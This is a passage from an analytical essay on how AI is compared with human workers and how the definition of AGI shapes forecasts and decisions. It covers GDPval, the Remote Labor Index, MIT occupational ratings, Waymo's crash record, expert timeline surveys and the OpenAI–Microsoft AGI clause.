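where M is the model's working time, R is the time the professional needs to review the result, w is the chance that it is good enough and H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 39% and H was 404 minutes. GPT-5 therefore worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but the expected time came to about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. With GPT-4o, which won just 12.5% of its comparisons, the professional would have finished sooner by ignoring the model. If w rose to 74% and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 219 minutes, a little over half of what the professional needs alone.

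Newer models have done the same tasks, but without being compared with professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, found in September that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. Brand and Burnham point out that in the firm's version, an AI judge compares the models with one another and is never given a professional's work. The firm's test can show that Astra is more efficient than Fable 5.1, but not how either compares with an account manager.

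### Real freelance projects

AI compares much less favorably with human workers on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly as freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models of jewelry and music arrangements. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues report in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that the professionals spent an average of 29 hours on each project and charged an average of $633.

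An AI agent gets the same brief and files the professional had. For each project, three trained evaluators compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Those six were cheap, making up 1.2% of the total cost. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

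The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026) first reported the Fable 5 result in *Import AI 464* as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. These results don't include models released in the autumn.

Better models explain only part of the sixfold rise. Some of the 2025 agents had to finish within an hour by default. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticized its work as a demanding client would. The later setup is fairer, since nobody would expect a freelancer to produce a good animation in an hour. The 2.5% figure therefore probably understated what AI could do in 2025.

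Mazeika and colleagues treat the original professional's work as the standard, so people score 100% by definition. Nobody seems to have measured how often a second professional would pass if given the same brief. The rate would surely be below 100%, since some freelancers are worse than others and any of them can misread a brief. If it were 80%, Fable 5 would still pass only about a fifth as often as the second professionals. The human pass rate will matter much more when automation rates reach 60% or 70%, because an AI that appears to fail a third of the time could then be as good as a typical freelancer.

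Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The audits are more convincing. The researchers rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had passed. They also rechecked 50 random projects and found no case among them of an evaluator wrongly failing the AI.

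Human evaluation is expensive, so the researchers also tried an AI judge. They tuned its threshold on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of the models' work, as human evaluators had. Then they had it judge work from two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

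The judge overrated the new models by a factor of two to three, although it ranked them in nearly the right order. According to the Center for AI Safety, judging these projects well requires opening the files in professional software and using it competently, which is what current agents are worst at. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted a handsome picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge that looked only at the picture would miss this. A threshold tuned on empty files and 8-second videos probably does little to help a judge catch poor work that looks good.

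The researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the whole budget, each success would cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. Many attempts will have cost less, and prices keep falling, but a client would also have to find the one project in six that was good enough.

### Ratings by people who know the work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) covered far more kinds of work, but in less depth. They started with the US Labor Department's list of tasks in each occupation and kept those for which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks that included all the necessary information. Each example went to five of 41 models, which had to answer in at most 700 words.

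People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them. The raters did not know that AI had written the answers. The first version of the study, from April 2026, covered more than 11,000 tasks. The July revision has 12,078 examples and about 61,000 ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Needs editing or has to be redone | 40% |
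| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

AI's work was usable without edits 60% of the time, at least as good as an average worker's 49.7% of the time, and better than an average worker's 27% of the time, so the same ratings can support different headlines. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, compared AI to a disenchanted intern who meets the minimum but struggles to produce quality work. That comparison fits the ratings poorly, at least in the July version, where "minimally sufficient" was the rarest of the three passing grades and 45% of the usable answers got the top one. An employer can expect most answers to be either good or in need of fixing, and few to be barely adequate.

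The 60% is an average over all 41 models, some of which date from 2023. The best models did better, and their success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest model in the study came out in August 2025, so the results don't directly measure Fable 5 or Astra.

The raters did not score any answers from human workers. Each rater judged AI against their own idea of an "average worker", and people may remember their colleagues as better or worse than they are. If the raters had also scored real workers' answers, perhaps half of those would have earned an 8 or a 9, which would make AI's 49.7% about equal to the workers' result. Workers might also have done much better or much worse, and we can't tell which from this study.

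The raters judged answers by reading them, so a fluent answer with a factual error could pass. The researchers did screen the raters strictly, discarding and replacing about 43% of the data they first collected because participants had failed attention checks, rushed or contradicted themselves.

Success rates were lowest for legal tasks, at 49.8%, and highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%. The study left out physical work, so the repair tasks were things like written instructions and reports, and the results don't show that AI would be better at a plumber's job than a lawyer's. The rate for computer and mathematical tasks was only 55.6%, which seems odd for systems known for writing code. The format may explain some of this, since the models couldn't open files or try anything out.

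### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars drive on public streets, so they can be judged by their crash record rather than by what a client or manager might think of their work. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes compared with the 1,020 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. About 3 crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of who was at fault.

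The result depends heavily on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers build in four steps:

1. They take police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both drivers' miles are in the total, so both vehicles have to count. Using the number of crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.
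3. They raise the injury rate, because people never report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes.

The third step is the easiest to question, because the 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for Phoenix or Los Angeles. Without that step, the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower than that.

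Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of the difference between San Francisco and Phoenix comes from the human drivers' crash rates, which were 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates were 0.67 and 0.56. The same car shows a larger reduction in a city with worse human drivers or more difficult streets.

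The human benchmark is an average that includes impaired drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers or with taxi drivers, but nobody publishes how many miles these groups drive. Even on the fairly strict assumption that unimpaired drivers have half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, published an outside check of Waymo's own analysis in July. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo must report even slight scrapes, which people don't call the police about, so for the study itself, *Rise of the machines*, the researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported.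 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the reduction for injury crashes as 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS data end in December 2024, and the numbers for individual cities are uncertain. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

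In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On November 5, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people were present, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over the same problem. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) says the recall report described more than a dozen such incidents.

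According to Waymo, the cars hit nothing in the construction zones and nobody was hurt, so these incidents don't add to its crash rate. A car that drives through a closed lane while the workers happen to be further up the road has the same crash record as one that stops at the cones. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure can't be used to compare Waymo with human drivers there.

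The crash data are still excellent evidence about injuries on city streets. But a regulator also has to consider harm that hasn't happened yet, and the closures showed a specific weakness that remained after an attempt to fix it. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that they shared the error, as copies of one system tend to.

People drive into closures too, but the rate per mile needed for a fair comparison is hard to measure because a driver who backs out rarely tells anyone. In July, before the ban, the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quoted the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, who complained that people had expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting how many people human drivers kill. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would ban Waymo over a single mistake. It fits California's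 decision less well, since the DMV left Waymo's service on city streets alone and asked for proof that the cars could handle closures.

### Why the scores were so far apart

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test, APEX-Agents, in which AI does tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
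|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Finance, consulting and law | Mostly visual and audio projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Who judges | Professionals, against a professional's work | An AI, against a list of criteria | People, against a professional's work |
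| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

A single model's scores also varied widely, so the spread isn't explained by different models holding the top scores. On the two tests that use a professional's work as the standard, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons in GDPval but passed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The length of the work isn't a good explanation either. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a middling score. Within the Remote Labor Index, the models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a skilled musician, but they took only minutes on some digital art and coding projects that take people hours.

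The type of work explains much more. GPT-5.2 was good at text and spreadsheets and bad at animation and 3D models, and each test contains mostly one or the other. The Remote Labor Index deliberately sharpened this contrast by leaving out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. That is a sensible way to build a test that will stay useful for years, but it makes the automation rate a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. The rate would have been higher if the sample had included the writing jobs.

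If a marketing agency's work were 90% written reports and 10% video, and GPT-5.2 did as well on each as it did on the corresponding test, the model would match or beat the staff on about 64% of projects. At an agency with the opposite mix, the figure would be about 9%. Neither agency could learn much from an average of the two test results.

### From tasks to a job

Even a perfect score on all three tests would not mean AI could take over the jobs the tasks come from. Brand and Burnham give several reasons. The AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, whereas people ask questions, show drafts and get feedback. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, someone has already collected the relevant files and removed everything else. None of the tasks depends on the company's wider policies or plans, which an employee has to keep in mind.

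In the test, the account manager's request for a medical equipment quote comes with the right price list. At a real company, there might be three price lists, one of them out of date, and a colleague who promised this client a discount last spring. Finding all this out may take most of the morning, after which writing the quote is easy.

There is some direct evidence that AI does worse when it has to work out the context of a task for itself. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The low scores on APEX-Agents, which hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones, are consistent with this. But its designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so it is unclear how much of the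 difficulty came from the irrelevant files.

Professionals would also do worse with vague instructions, but GDPval didn't test any of them that way. An outside consultant on her first day wouldn't know about a discount the company offered last spring. Part of an employee's advantage is knowledge gained over years at the company, and the company could give an AI some of that knowledge by writing things down and letting it search the records. How much of the employee's advantage would remain is an open question, and these tests don't measure it.

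Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the results, as many programmers already do. That checking could limit how much time AI saves. In GDPval's data, a professional needs 109 minutes to review work that would take her 404 minutes to do. Even if the AI never failed, she would finish only about 3.6 times as fast, unless she learned to review faster or stopped reviewing everything.

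More recent tests tend to use longer tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks based on professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Their average scores are 77.4% and 73.1%, which suggests that they often get most of a task right but fail to finish it properly. Without a human baseline, the pass rates measure how far AI is from completing every task, but not how it compares with the people who do such work now.

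## How the choice of test changes forecasts and decisions

Two people can agree about everything AI will be able to do in each of the next fifty years and still give different dates for AGI, because they mean different things by the term. Three leaders of OpenAI did something like this within ten days in 2026, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Sam Altman said the company wasn't quite at AGI but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it had come 80% of the way. Then Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. All three presumably knew the same models well, so they probably agreed on what those models could do.

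### Two wordings, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to think about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

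The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for the automation of every occupation until 2116. This gap makes little sense if an occupation is a set of tasks, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply would already have automated every occupation. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

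Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon's whole working day may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common kind of occupation they named, so many respondents were probably thinking of work much like their own. Some may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

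Even small effects of this kind can move the date by many years. The forecast probability for occupations rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, anything that makes respondents 5 points less confident delays the 50% date by about a decade.

Even the form of the question changed the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues gave respondents a year and asked for the probability that machines would do every task by then, the date at which the probability reached 50% was 34 years away. It was only 17 years away when they gave respondents the probability and asked for the year.

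Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI announced its proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes, after three. The forecast of 2047 is therefore weak evidence about when machines will do every task, though the 69-year gap is still good evidence that a question's wording affects the answers.

### What current forecasts date

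Forecasters have since defined the event more precisely. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), already asked about machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". This compares machines with paid workers task by task across the whole economy, using 2019 performance as the fixed standard.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that asked panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does,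 expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of prediction, expected it in 2047.

The date is conditional, which is easy to miss when people quote it. The experts gave roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. If we treat their medians as one person's forecast, the date with even odds is closer to 2057.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts two other events, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher and the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

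| Event | Forecast | Who forecasts it |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours | 2030; 2028 | The institute's experts; its superforecasters |
| Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050; 2047, if it happens before 2100 | The institute's experts; its superforecasters |
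| AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | AI Futures Project |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI Futures Project |

Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from their definitions, since replacing AI researchers means mastering one occupation and the panel's event covers all office work. But definitions can't explain the last row. A system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks should easily beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them, so the panel was forecasting the easier event. Yet its experts gave that event only about a 20% chance by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give the harder one at least a 35% chance before 2028. The panel's conditions about price and availability might delay its event by a year or two, but hardly by decades, so the two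 groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The two groups also had different evidence. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. The panel answered six months earlier. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, although what he was forecasting hadn't changed.

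People can also disagree about the same event when they have the same evidence. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted strong disagreement about whether the growth of METR's time horizons will speed up, which can greatly change a forecast.

It's hard to say who is more optimistic about AI progress without specifying the event being forecast. Compared with Lifland, a commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* expected AI to take over coding sooner but to beat top experts later. FutureSearch compared several forecasters under a single definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admitted that this definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

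Brockman and Gary Marcus disagree partly about the definition of AGI and partly about the facts. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Brockman as saying earlier in 2026 that he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, by which he meant AI that is still jagged but can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus, who calls language models "deeply flawed imitators", wouldn't accept that as AGI. But he also argued that the gains from more data and computing power had begun to fade, which is a factual claim, and METR's November estimate counts against it.

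### Turning the term into a bet

Marcus has also turned this argument into a bet that can be settled. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes the bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

| Level | Tasks |
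|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

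Neither man had to define intelligence, because judges acceptable to both would decide the result. They suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They ruled out using ten completely separate systems, since ten specialized programs would be little evidence of generality.

Some readers reasonably complained that the tasks demand far more than average intelligence. An AI that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the four harder ones. The average adult would fail at least six of the ten. So even if Marcus wins, AI might still qualify as AGI under any definition based on the median adult.

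The bet is also vague about how often AI has to succeed. One of Marcus and Brundage's readers objected that you can always get "a single fluke", such as one brief with no invented cases. A system that invents a case in half its briefs has a 99.9% chance of writing at least one clean brief in ten attempts, but no sensible law firm would use it.

Only the proof task has a numerical pass mark: the system would have to get all 20 test papers right. A system that handles each paper correctly 90% of the time would pass 12% of the time (0.9^20), and it would need to be right about 96.6% of the time to have an even chance. This standard rules out flukes, but it may also be stricter than mathematicians themselves could meet. The tasks about novels and code use the word "reliably", so the judges would have to choose the pass mark.

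Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* shows one way to fix this. One of its predictions is about AI that can tell when a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they have touched. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules. Marcus and Brundage's judges could do something similar by having lawyers write 20 briefs under the same conditions as the AI and checking both sets for errors.

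### From the average person to the best

If AI went from the level of an average human to that of the best in a year, the choice between those two levels would hardly change a forecaster's dates. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* describes an argument that AI would cross the human range very quickly. Its author found the argument convincing before seeing how gradually chess programs had improved.

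AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, has timed how long AI took to cross the human performance range in several tasks. The chess figure comes from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the Go figure from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the other two from its summaries (2020).

| Skill | Passage | Time taken |
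|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Labeling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Three of these periods start at beginner level, so machines took less time to go from *average* to best. Chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best player on record. If programs had gained points at a steady pace, the upper half of that range alone would have taken them about 25 years. Better figures are scarce. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to measure how long machines took to go from average to superhuman, but for some tasks researchers had only tested machines against experts.

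Forecasting itself is a recent example. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noticed that nearly every leading model from six months earlier beat the public's median forecast when given tools. Professionals were still far ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives their lead over bots on the forecasting site Metaculus as 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then 8.9, 17.7 and, by the second quarter of 2025, 20.0. The margins of error are wide, but anyone who extrapolated from those four numbers would have expected AI to fall further behind professionals.

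AI instead caught up with professional forecasters. In May 2026 the best model was well short of the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But on questions from May to August, a team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points of ten professionals, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. AI seems to have gone from better than the public to level with professionals in perhaps a year or two, although the questions and scoring differed.

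Lifland and colleagues allow for an even faster transition in AI research. In one version of their model, AI typically matches a median researcher's taste in experiments in September 2026 and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A five-month transition would be about a hundred times as fast as the one in chess, but chess programs didn't help write their successors. If the model is right, definitions based on the median researcher and the best researcher will give almost the same date, but the dates could be decades apart if AI research turns out to be more like chess.

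### A contract that depended on AGI

A great deal of money once depended on what OpenAI and Microsoft meant by AGI. According to Huxiu, OpenAI insisted on a clause in their agreement under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and the clause was meant to stop one company from owning it. But the contract did not clearly define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger, reportedly a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

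Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the clause in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed *after* AGI, but its exclusive rights would still end at AGI. Willison, a programmer who traced the clause's history on his blog, adds that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

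Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the trigger. Under the April 27 amendment, Microsoft's license runs to 2032 and the revenue-sharing to 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI may also now offer all its services through any cloud provider.

Every version of the trigger had a different weakness. A board declaration left the decision to the side that would gain from declaring AGI. Accountants can measure profit, but a very popular chatbot could earn $100 billion without being AGI, and an AGI with many cheap competitors might never earn that much. A panel would have been more neutral, but its members would still have had to choose a standard, such as the median adult or Einstein. A fixed date avoids disputes because it doesn't depend on AI progress, but it means Microsoft now keeps its license until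 2032 even if OpenAI builds something far beyond AGI in 2027, which the original clause was supposed to prevent.

The companies had commercial reasons to want certainty, and Huxiu sensibly doesn't guess at their motives. But a contract that depends on AGI needs something like Marcus and Brundage's list, with named tasks, a required success rate and judges chosen in advance, so that the parties don't end up arguing over what counts as AGI when the stakes are highest.

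### When organizations set the pace

Some researchers think that even if AGI were well defined, knowing when it will arrive would do little to help predict when AI will change most people's lives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of social change will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations adapt than by how quickly AI improves.

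Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so a smarter model wouldn't get a drug to patients much sooner. They want researchers to ask whether testing could become faster, for instance through computer simulation. They also criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, and mention the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

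Suppose an insurer needs eight years to replace its old software, satisfy its regulator and retrain its staff. If good enough AI arrives in 2027, the claims department changes in 2035, and if the AI arrives a year later, so does the change. Completing this work in four years instead of eight would make more difference than any plausible improvement in the model.

A new insurer could start with AI and no old software, and take customers from a slower one. AI could also do some of the reorganizing. These objections suggest that the delays will shrink, though a new company still needs a license and customers who trust it.

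The argument is weakest for AI research, where a few companies build the models, use them at once and badly want them to work. Narayanan accepts something close to this in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he says his view of AI holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He also says no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could agree with him about jobs and with Lifland and colleagues about 2027, since the two forecasts concern different workplaces, offices and laboratories.

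The two groups also disagree about the laboratories. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Lifland and colleagues rely more on estimates of how much research has already sped up. Both findings may be right, because AI that can't yet write a good paper alone could still speed up a lab a great deal. The groups disagree only about how soon AI will take on the open-ended work.

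### Choosing a test for a decision

The argument from alternatives implies that employers should compare AI with human workers when deciding whether to deploy a system or how to plan this year's staffing. But an insurer's decision to train a claims clerk for a 30-year career depends on what AI will be able to do later, so the insurer needs a forecast about claims work rather than AGI.

Safety rules need a measure of broad ability because developers have to choose safeguards before they know who will use a model or for what. Some of the most dangerous uses, such as designing a weapon, also have no ordinary worker to compare the model with. But writing "AGI" into such a rule would be a mistake, because companies would then have the same reason to argue about the word as OpenAI and Microsoft did. A rule based on specified tests of particular abilities would be much easier to enforce.

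Preparing for AI that does AI research also requires looking beyond single tasks. An AI may write code better than any engineer while people still choose which experiments to run, and comparing it with engineers on coding wouldn't show this. Governments and labs would learn more from testing the whole research process, including its open-ended parts, and from estimates like METR's of how fast a lab is progressing overall.

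People can disagree about when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive and still make the same decision about preparing for one. Suppose being caught unprepared would do ten times as much harm as preparing now, and preparing would prevent that harm. Then preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is more likely than not, and Zvi thinks it slightly less likely than not, so both should prepare. Someone who gives it a 3% chance would reasonably wait, and for that person the disagreement about dates is worth resolving. Zvi adds that a plan should also work if nothing dramatic happens in 2027.
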